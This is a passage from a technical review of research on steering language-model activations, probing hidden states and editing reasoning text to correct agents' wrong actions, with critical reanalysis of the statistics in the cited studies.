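In Qwen3-8B, the tested channel contained 87 errors in which the model called a tool when it should have declined. The router flagged 72 of them and missed 15. After the edit, 20 of the flagged decisions were still tool calls, 38 had changed to declining, and 14 had changed to another wrong action. The target-hit rate, the share of changed decisions that reached the right action, was therefore 38/52, or 0.73. The target gain was (38 − 14)/87, or 0.276. This measure is positive only when more than half of the changed decisions reach the right action.

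The edit also fixed two errors outside the channel and introduced no new ones. Correct choices rose from 211 to 251 out of 548, so the edited model was still wrong more than half the time.

The table shows the four models whose records include every outcome. The Phi-3.5-mini row combines three channels and counts only the errors that the router flagged.

| Model | Errors | Reached right action | Reached another wrong action | Unchanged | Correct decisions flagged | Broken |
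|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 35 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 60 | 50 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 69 | 11 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 200 | 107 | 46 | 47 | 93 | 52 |

Phi-3.5-mini had the largest net gain in the table, +55 (107 − 52), but the edit broke 56% of the correct decisions it touched. Even with a stricter router that flagged only inputs scoring at least 0.9, the edit broke more than half of the correct decisions it touched.

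### Uncertain gains and random directions

Before opening the test data, Li and Li set ten conditions for certifying a repair in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B. One condition required the whole 95% confidence interval for the target-hit rate to lie above 0.5. Qwen3-8B met all ten, with an interval of 0.60 to 0.85. Qwen3-4B (rate 0.58, interval 0.46 to 0.70) and Gemma-2-9B (rate 0.63, interval starting at 0.44) failed the interval condition, so Li and Li declined to certify a repair in either model.

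The two Qwen models had net gains of +40 and +39, too close to tell them apart by that measure alone. The test was too small to tell whether the smaller model's edit fails, so the refusal does not show that it does. The researchers estimate that it would take about 245 decisions that move away from the wrong action to show that a true rate of 0.58 is above one half, and Qwen3-4B had 64.

The certificate for Qwen3-8B is also weak evidence about collateral damage. Its rule limits breakage to 5% of all 211 correct decisions, but the router flagged only six of them. None of the six broke, but the true damage rate among flagged correct decisions could still be as high as 39%. Showing that this rate is below 5% would take at least 59 flagged correct decisions with no breaks, and none of the models met that standard.

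The direction of the edit mattered in these three models. In each one, Li and Li repeated the edit at the same strength along 59 random directions, and none matched the target gain of the chosen direction. In Qwen3-8B, the largest gain from a random direction was 0.023, compared with 0.276 from the chosen direction.

Random directions did much better in some of their earlier experiments. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit fixed 92 decisions and broke 13, for a net gain of 79. Ten random directions averaged a net gain of about 25, and the best reached 50. When a model often makes the same wrong choice, a disturbance that moves it away from that choice can improve accuracy by luck. The surviving records do not show how many of Qwen2.5-7B's other changed decisions went from one wrong action to another.

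In Mistral 7B, the chosen direction gained 12 decisions, fewer than the average of 29 for random directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, as many as five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. So there is no good evidence that the chosen direction caused the gains in these two models.

Removing the router lowered the channel's net gain from 38 to 13 in Qwen3-8B, where the edit broke 29 of the 176 correct decisions it touched. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it raised the net gain from 79 to 94, because the edit reached more errors and the additional repairs outweighed the extra damage.

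### Changing the output scores instead

Li and Li also tested a baseline that shifts the scores of the possible actions by a fixed amount when the router flags an input, without changing the hidden states. In Qwen3-8B, the baseline had almost the same net gain as the internal edit.

| Qwen3-8B | Internal edit | Output-score shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed, all channels | 40 | 41 |
| Correct decisions broken | 0 | 2 |
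| Net gain | +40 | +39 |
| Reached right action, tested channel | 38 | 37 |
| Reached another wrong action, tested channel | 14 | 21 |
| Target-hit rate | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The internal edit sent fewer decisions to another wrong action, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Results from the other two models are inconclusive. In Qwen3-4B, the score shift corrected 44 errors and the internal edit corrected 37, but the score shift broke six correct decisions and the internal edit broke one. In Gemma-2-9B, the internal edit had the higher target gain (0.073 against 0.052).

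The choice of channel may also have favoured the internal edit. The researchers report that they set aside another channel, in which the model called a tool when it should have asked for information, because the score shift did better than the internal edit there on development data. The score shift also takes less compute. The router in Qwen3-8B reads layer 26 and the internal edit is made at layer 21, so the edit requires a second forward pass for every flagged input, whereas the scores can be shifted after the first.

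## Agents that reason in text before they act

Most agents in the tool-call and clarification studies chose an action almost immediately after reading the prompt. Reasoning models write out their thinking first, which puts a long text between the prompt and the action. In the maze, gpt-oss-20b wrote a median of 1,480 tokens before each move, and once wrote 9,733.

The model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each new token can depend on the hidden states of all the earlier ones. An edit at the end of the prompt can therefore affect the action directly, through the edited hidden state, or indirectly, by changing the reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't change, it may outweigh the edit's direct effect. An edit at the end of the reasoning leaves the text already written unchanged, so that text may outweigh it too.

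In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled individual tokens in answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They found many tokens, including some punctuation marks, where choosing a different token led to a very different outcome.

### When the agent settles on a move

Okcu and colleagues tracked how the agent's preferred move changed during 1,276 maze decisions. They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, added a fixed phrase to make the model answer immediately, and compared its probabilities for the four moves. They defined the commitment point as the earliest of these points after which the preferred move stays the same.

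The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, and the preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times before commitment. The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. In 753 decisions, the researchers could find a sentence in which the model settled on its move in writing. This sentence almost always came after the commitment point, by a median of 523 tokens.

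"Commitment" may be too strong a word, because every trace has such a point by definition. Even when the eventual move already had a probability above 0.9, the preference later changed in 8.9% of cases. Some early commitments may also reflect an initial bias. In decisions where the agent went right, that move had an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. The corresponding figure for decisions where it went up or down was 0.14.

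If the agent changed its preference because it had corrected a mistake about the maze, its answers to questions about the maze should change at the same time. The researchers tested this in 46 decisions by asking six questions after each sentence: whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right at only 14 of those points (2.1%). In 161 cases the agent switched from an optimal move to a worse one, and in 66 of these all six answers stayed correct.

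However, the six questions cover only part of what the agent needs to know to plan a route. The agent could misplace the goal or notice a dead end three cells away without changing any of the six answers. Given the 2.1% figure, most changes are unlikely to come from corrected beliefs about the agent's immediate surroundings, but they could still come from corrected beliefs about the rest of the maze.

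### Early commitment in other tasks

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found similar timing for gpt-oss-20b on maths, logic and science questions. They forced an answer after each sentence of reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. For gpt-oss-20b, that sentence came on average 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the dataset. For Google's gemma-4-26B, it often came after only 13% to 23%.

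In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer within one sentence. In the maze, the same model's preferences sharpened gradually. The two studies used different tasks and different definitions, one based on the largest jump in confidence and the other on the last change of preference.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in the model's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept all the text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95%. Their conclusion that the later reasoning has little or no effect on the answer seems too strong, because changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers.

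How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, a probe could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. A second language model that read only the text could not predict it until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe was much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning progressed.

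Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance in this study. The successful probes combined hidden states from many tokens, which suggests that information about the answer is spread across the text. Editing one token's hidden state could easily leave most of that information unchanged.

### Steering before and after the model settles

If a model settles on an answer partway through its reasoning, steering should work better before that point than after it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.2 3B on four questions in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* To steer towards an answer, they averaged the hidden states from 500 runs that ended in that answer and subtracted the average from 500 runs that ended in another. They added the resulting vector from a chosen token onwards and sampled ten continuations.

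In one question, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model must work out the result of selling it for 25.75, which is a 3% profit. At token 114, the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and it later answered that there was a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly often before that word and almost never after it. Across the tokens of this answer, steering success correlated moderately (R = 0.57) with the probability that the model would reach the correct answer without steering.

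The result fits the idea that steering fails once a model has committed to a decision, but the word "loss" could also explain it. The model could attend to that word at every later token, so the steering vector had to overcome the text as well as any internal commitment. Four questions in one small model are also too few to show how general the pattern is.

### Text edits and activation edits in the maze

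Okcu and colleagues tried to redirect gpt-oss-20b's moves by changing either its reasoning text or its hidden states. In one experiment, they kept the prompt from one decision, which showed the agent's real position, but substituted reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the substituted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where they cut the reasoning, and the original decision's move 0.13 to 0.17.

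Another experiment added a sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that it should double-check and that the correct move was its current second choice. The table compares these text edits with edits to the hidden states of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning. "Confidence" is the probability the model gave at that point to the move it eventually made.

| Edit | Chose the intended move |
|---|---|
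| Sentence naming another move, confidence below 0.7 | 100% |
| Same, confidence 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| Same, confidence 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| Same, confidence 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |
| Transplanted reasoning, cut near its end | 68.9% |
| Whole 12-token state replaced, best layer | 20.8% |
| Steering direction added | 3.6% |
| Random direction added | 3.6% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so the effect of the other sentence came mainly from its content. Telling the model to ignore the transplanted reasoning changed its move in only 5.8% of cases.

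The text edits had larger effects, but the comparison is uneven because the inserted sentence states the answer just before the model has to give one, so the model only needs to repeat it. Copying cannot fully explain the transplant results, because transplants cut after 10% of the reasoning worked nearly as well as later ones, and the model typically first mentioned a possible move about 30% of the way through. The strength of these early results is surprising, since in ordinary runs the eventual move had an average probability of only 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning. The transplanted traces may have come from decisions that the model settled unusually early.

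The steering test had no positive control, because the researchers knew of no direction that reliably steers this model. Its failure could be due to the direction, the layer or the dose. They had chosen the 12-token window because a probe there could predict how decided the model was, which is different from predicting which move it preferred. Replacing the whole window changed the move in 25.0% of cases, usually to the donor's move, so the window does contain some information about the move. The reported percentages would fit samples as small as 24 pairs, so they may be imprecise.

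The edits also differ in size. Transplanted text changes the hidden states of hundreds or thousands of tokens in every layer, whereas the patch changed those of at most 12 tokens in one layer and left the rest of the original reasoning in place. Text can affect the action only through the hidden states it produces, so copying all of them into another run would have the same effect as transplanting the text. The experiment therefore cannot show that actions depend on text instead of activations, but it does show that one well-chosen sentence can redirect a model that several small activation edits failed to redirect.

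Finally, the researchers made the model answer immediately after each edit. In normal use, it would have kept reasoning and might have rejected the inserted sentence, so text edits may change an agent's actual moves less often than the success rates suggest. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes a test that avoids both this problem and the copying problem. In that test, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error, inserted confidence ratings such as 10%, which do not name an answer, and let the models continue. They report that the models acted on the ratings.

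### Steering that lasts through a long trace

Activation steering can control some aspects of long reasoning. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models. The models stated an answer about eight times on average before they stopped reasoning, although in about 87% of traces they gave the same answer every time. After each statement, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

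Cheng and colleagues added this direction at every token, starting from an answer partway through the reasoning. The models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and repeated their answers about four fewer times. Subtracting the direction added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five answers. Accuracy changed little in either case. They also found that this direction controlled stopping more reliably than the confidence expressed in the model's written reasoning did.

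This is the opposite of the ranking in the maze, but the targets differ. The confidence direction controls when a model stops, and most traces contained only one answer to stop on. Changing which answer the model gives may be much harder. The researchers also steered at every token, so the edit's effect did not have to last through thousands of tokens of unedited text.

Even continuous steering can fail to control what a model writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every token. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. It restarted in 7.4% of its answers and gave a better second attempt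 in 3.8%. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved their answers this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

The models may have been responding to the edit itself or only to the off-topic text it produced. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the off-topic openings without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering in a matched test, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

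McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether on-topic text explains why the model stays on topic after a restart. The steered model's text scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matched length, and 54.5 after its own correction. They conclude that on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. But they selected corrected answers in which the second attempt had improved, so the last score is probably too high.

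The same process could undo a helpful edit, because a model that reads its own steered text cannot distinguish steering meant to help from steering that was not. Spontaneous recovery was rare in these tests, but a prompt telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it went off topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%. Reasoning agents that often check their work might also reverse edits more often, though none of the five models tested was a reasoning model.

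### Reasoning as an alternative to editing

Reasoning may also narrow the belief-action gap without any edit, as it did in the maze. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested this for tool use. They first asked each model to list the tools a task required, without letting it use any. In a separate run, the model could do the task freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it called. They then calculated

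directional gap = share of tasks judged correctly but acted on wrongly − share judged wrongly but acted on correctly

On 310 tasks that required tools, this gap was 42.58 percentage points for the standard version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 for the reasoning version. But not every reasoning model has a small gap. DeepSeek-R1's was 44.51 points on the same tasks.

The results were different on 398 tasks that required no tools. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether tools were needed but then acted wrongly.

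| Model, without → with reasoning | Tools required | No tools required |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 43.9% → 4.3% | 1.8% → 19.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.4% → 6.8% | 27.1% → 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3% → 6.1% | 23.1% → 42.0% |

The increases in the last column are partly due to better judgement, since a model has to judge a task correctly before it can fail to act on that judgement. But the models' actions also got worse. When the reported shares are added up, Qwen3-235B correctly avoided tools in about 45% of these tasks without reasoning and 18% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 21% to 11%. Part of the improvement on tasks that required tools may therefore come from the models calling tools more often in general. An edit that pushed every decision towards a tool call would produce the same pattern.

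In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) separated two steps at which a poker agent's action can diverge from its written reasoning: from the reasoning to a stated decision, and from that decision to the action. When agents had to write their decision on a labelled line, their actions differed from it only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A simpler method, which searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", gave mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. Most of these apparent mismatches were measurement errors, because the reasoning often mentioned several options before settling on one.

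More of the mistakes came before the stated decision. In a separate test, Haiku had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a decision rule and its decision. Pot odds are the amount needed to call divided by the size of the pot after the call, so calling 10 to win a pot of 50 gives odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning with pot odds of 0.167. Under the rule it should have raised, but it called on the grounds that its hand was only marginally strong.

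Decisions that broke the stated rule made up 33.4% of Haiku's classifiable errors and 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. Almost all of Haiku's rule-breaking decisions (99.5%) were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced its rule-breaking from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions.

These cases resemble a belief-action gap inside the written reasoning, since the model has the right numbers but draws the wrong conclusion from them. However, the rule supplied in the prompt is crude. Pot odds show whether calling is profitable, but a player who raises must also consider how opponents will respond. Some of Haiku's caution may be reasonable poker, even though it broke the rule.

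### Writing down an updated belief

Some agents fail because they overlook what they have just observed. In *Seeing Isn’t Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out household tasks in text. An agent looking for a knife might read that there is one on the table and then search a drawer. Agents trained on example solutions made this kind of mistake in 77% of failed runs and 7% of successful ones.

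The researchers took 100 such cases from trained agents and asked the models yes-or-no questions about what they had overlooked. The models' answers still leaned towards the wrong belief after the observation, so most of these cases were failures to update a belief. When the researchers described the true situation in the prompt, the agents completed the tasks much more often.

In practice nobody can supply the true situation, so Wang and colleagues had the agent write its own update at each step:

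1. It states what it expected its last action to achieve.
2. It compares this expectation with what it observed.
3. It rewrites its summary of the situation and chooses the next action from that summary.

They tested this with DeepSeek V3.2, using prompts alone, and with two small Qwen models that they trained to write the updates. The table shows success rates on unseen tasks in two of their three test environments, ALFWorld (the household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments).

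| Agent, without → with written updates | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 42.3% → 47.6% | 46.0% → 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning before each action | 47.6% → 49.8% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 70.8% → 79.1% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

The gains for DeepSeek were smaller when it already reasoned before acting, so the updates may partly duplicate ordinary reasoning. The trained agents gained more, but their training also changed what they learned to write. The method also replaces the full history of actions and observations with a short summary, which may help a small model even if its beliefs are no more accurate.

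The household agents often had a wrong belief, and they did much better once the prompt contained the right one. The problem in the matrix games was different, because the decoded belief was usually accurate enough to support a better choice, and writing it into the prompt did not consistently raise payoffs.

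## Internal error signals and wrong answers

In many tasks, a model gives one answer and has no later turn to fix a mistake. Researchers studying these tasks look for a signal in the hidden states that the answer is wrong, then test whether an edit based on that signal corrects the answer.

### Steering towards the truth

Early results were encouraging. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on TruthfulQA. This benchmark has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what medieval scholars thought about the shape of the Earth. The method edits the outputs of attention heads:

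1. The researchers paired each question with true and false answers and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.
2. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, they took the direction θ from the average output for false answers to the average for true ones. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the outputs along θ.
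4. While the model wrote its answer, they changed each chosen head's output z at every token to z′ = z + ασθ. They settled on α = 15, which moves a head's output by 15 standard deviations.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The edit raised it from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, and from 30.5% to 43.5% in LLaMA itself. For LLaMA, a prompt with worked examples reached 49.5% without any edit, and adding the edit raised that to 51.4%. Edits along random directions had almost no effect.

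Li and colleagues motivated the method with a 40-point gap between the accuracy of the probes and the accuracy of the model's own answers. A probe that classifies answers as true or false would be right half the time by guessing, but a model that writes its own answers has no such baseline. The gap therefore overstates how much correct information the model represented but left out of its answers.

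TruthfulQA also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and stronger edits produced more of these replies. In Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. These figures imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

The benchmark suits this kind of edit because a model has often read both the misconception and the correction, so steering only has to make the correction more likely. The edit also helped a little on other sets of questions, raising accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on real Google queries. But that test compared the probabilities of a true and a false answer, both supplied by the researchers, so the model never had to produce the fact itself.

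### Missed hazards in clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of edit on a medical safety task. They gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous and 256 benign.

A keyword search classified each of Qwen 2.5 7B's free-text replies as raising an alarm or not. By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A linear probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues call the difference a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

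The researchers tried to close the gap by editing Qwen and Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts, and users can set the strength of each one by hand. The Steerling results below cover only the cases written by a physician.

| Edit | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
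| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 sparse autoencoder features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction added, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
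| Qwen: random direction added, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The edits at layers 22 and 23 have different names in the paper, "activation patching" and "truthfulness separator vector", but they are almost the same. Both add the difference between the average hidden states for detected and missed hazards at the last token. The study is therefore closer to comparing three methods than four.

The sparse autoencoder result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. It was also not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active on each token. Clamping random features changed no decisions either, although adding a random direction at the lowest dose shown changed 14. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, but a poor autoencoder or a fault in the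 code would explain the result just as well. They report no positive control that could rule out these explanations.

### How large the triage gap is

The 53-point difference comes from subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC, but the two measure different things. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that a detector catches at one threshold, regardless of how many false alarms it raises. AUROC reflects how well the detector ranks hazards above benign cases. A detector that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 50%.

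Accuracy is a fairer way to compare the probe with the model. The model was right about 65 hazards and 216 benign cases, or 70.3% of the total. The probe classified 96.3% correctly, 26 percentage points more.

Even this gap may owe a lot to how the researchers put the cases together. A physician wrote half of them, including 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. The rest were real messages from patients. A classifier that recognised only the source, and called every physician-written case a hazard, would catch 91.7% of the hazards and raise false alarms on 26.6% of the benign cases. For a yes-or-no rule of this kind,

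AUROC = (1 + sensitivity − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.917 − 0.266) / 2 = 0.83

This rule would classify 80% of the cases correctly, more than Qwen did, without using any medical information. Basu and colleagues do not report how well the probe performs within either half of the data, so its 98.2% score could partly reflect differences in writing style. The probe also scored 96.4% at the first layer, where the model has done little computation. Training and testing a probe on the physician-written cases alone would show how much of the signal concerns hazards.

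The keyword search also missed many useful replies. For instance, it accepted "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised Qwen's measured sensitivity to 72.9% and reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39. In about half of the apparent failures to act, therefore, the reply did contain the action, but the keyword search had not recognised it.

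The keyword problem may also affect the results of the edits. Basu and colleagues built the steering direction by comparing hazards that the original search had sorted as "detected" or "missed". The direction may therefore partly encode how the model words its advice, and some of the 19 fixes may only be changes of wording. The researchers argue that the problem does not bias their estimates because it affects steered and unsteered replies equally, but that may not hold if steering changes the wording.

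It is also unclear whether those 19 fixes count as repair. The researchers built the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they do not report how steering affected the benign cases. Qwen already raised false alarms on 40 of these. If the edit made Qwen raise the alarm more often on all cases, it would fix many missed hazards and break few detections, but the extra false alarms would go uncounted. The direction does seem to matter, since at α = 5 it produced a net gain of 10, while a random direction produced a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at α = 10.

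### Whether the answer format is to blame

A rival explanation is that triage tests understate what models can do because of the answer format they require. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 60 cases in two formats, with identical clinical text. The models had to pick one of four lettered options, from staying at home to going to an emergency department, in one format and could reply freely in the other.

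Gemma 3 4B was 16.7 percentage points more accurate in free text than in multiple choice. Gemma 3 12B was 10 points less accurate in free text, and Qwen3-8B was 6.7 points less accurate, though Qwen3-8B's difference could be chance. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised the 4B model's multiple-choice accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to its 71.7% in free text, so its poor score had depended on the original layout of the options.

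The researchers also trained probes to detect emergencies. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.95 on the tokens of the case description in every model and both formats. At the last prompt token, just before the model answers, it fell to about 0.87 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.82 in Gemma 3 12B and 0.50 in Qwen3-8B, which is chance. The fall in Qwen3-8B may be exaggerated, because the probes used features from a sparse autoencoder that failed to reconstruct about a third of the hidden state.

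Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the question format mainly affects how the model selects its answer, since the model represents the case description similarly in both formats. However, the signal at the last prompt token was about equally weak in both formats, so multiple choice alone cannot explain its loss. Editing the features most closely tied to the format changed at most two of the 60 multiple-choice answers.

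This account applies only indirectly to the triage experiments by Basu and colleagues, which used free text. Still, their probe averaged hidden states across the whole prompt, while their edits at layers 22 and 23 changed only the last token's, so the probe may have read information that was hardly present where they made the edit. The general warning about measurement also applies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that the same advice received different scores when models had to give it as a letter, and the keyword search had a similar effect on free text.

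### Knowing that an answer is wrong

In triage, changing "no hazard" to "hazard" is enough to correct a missed case. Most wrong answers have many possible replacements, and steering has done even worse on them than on triage.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong, then steered each model at the last prompt token along the difference between the right-answer and wrong-answer classes, using six steering strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected any wrong answers.

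The signal was weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability each model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did. The edit also changed the representation at just one token in one layer.

However, it is suspicious that Roy and colleagues found no corrections even when the models sampled their answers at random, because resampling alone would normally correct a few wrong answers. They do not report how often steering changed an answer or made a correct one wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the edit affected the output at all. Liu's failed attempts to correct medical answers are better evidence that this kind of steering does not work, because they had a positive control.

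Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, found a stronger signal in models that write code. They studied diffusion language models, which start from a sequence of blanks and fill it in over many steps, so a sign of an error can appear while the program can still change. Probes on six models predicted which of several attempts at the same problem would pass its tests, with AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. In one, DiffuCoder-7B, the probe could also often tell working programs from copies with a tiny fault, such as "<" replaced by "<=", so its predictions did not depend only on the style of the code.

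Steering DiffuCoder towards "passing" did not help:

| DiffuCoder-7B | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| No edit | 43.3% |
| Random directions, average of ten | 42.9% |
| Steered towards "passing" | 38.8% |
| Steered towards "failing" | 29.8% |

A second test on 30 tasks had a similar result. The model solved 15 without an edit, 14 when steered towards "passing" and 5 when steered towards "failing". The researchers also optimised a direction to make correct reference programs more probable. With that edit, the model solved 5 tasks, and the number of programs that compiled fell from 26 to 9.

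Miglani and colleagues suggest that knowing only whether a program passes or fails is not enough to repair it. One faulty program may need a different loop condition, and another a different algorithm. An average over many failures contains neither correction, but adding it to the model's internal representations can still break a program that would have worked.

These studies may have looked for the direction in the wrong place. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, searched much more thoroughly by training a tiny 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle they call ChainSearch. The model receives six numbers and must combine some of them to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425, one solution is 10 × 50 − 75. A wrong move can lead to a dead end, where the remaining numbers can no longer make the target.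 The model writes out each move and can write BACK to return to an earlier position.

A program can check whether the puzzle's target is still reachable after each step, so every step has an exact label. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning, though by then the written moves reveal much of the outcome. The researchers built steering vectors from probe weights, differences of means and direct optimisation, and tried them on attention heads, the residual stream and other components.

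No version of the edit reliably helped. When attention heads were edited on 256 test problems, the difference of means corrected five answers and broke four, direct optimisation corrected five and broke three, and steering all 22 heads with probe weights corrected three and broke seven. Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

Pushing a model towards "correct" could also backfire if the model uses the signal to judge its own work, because the edit could make a wrong answer register as correct. In ChainSearch, a model that represents a dead end as promising may be less likely to write BACK. When Yang and Jia steered models towards "right", the models kept more of their wrong answers. Pushing the other way could prompt a second attempt, but Nwadike and colleagues found that reversing the direction did not reliably help either.

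### Why "I don't know" is easier

Steering is much better at making a model decline to answer. Models often fail to decline when they should. In one test of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,369 questions, a linear probe distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups), but the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones, which included matters of opinion and predictions about the future.

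It also declined 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question was answerable. But "answerable" here means only that an answer exists, and declining a hard trivia question may be the right choice when the model doesn't know the answer. The probe may also have learned to recognise the type of question instead of whether it was answerable, because the answerable questions came from existing trivia and reading benchmarks and the others did not. This test involved no steering, so it does not show whether the model could use the signal.

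Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, did steer a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, along with Gemma 3 12B. They paired each question with a passage that might not contain the answer, and told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain it. They computed candidate directions from the difference between unanswerable and answerable questions, and kept the one that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable".

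| Average over four datasets and two models | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards declining | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Steered towards answering | 19.4% | 2.0% |

At full strength, the edit flips nearly every decision but repairs very little, because a model that declines everything is useless. The models still had some other information about which questions they could answer, since they declined almost ten times as many of the unanswerable ones (lower row).

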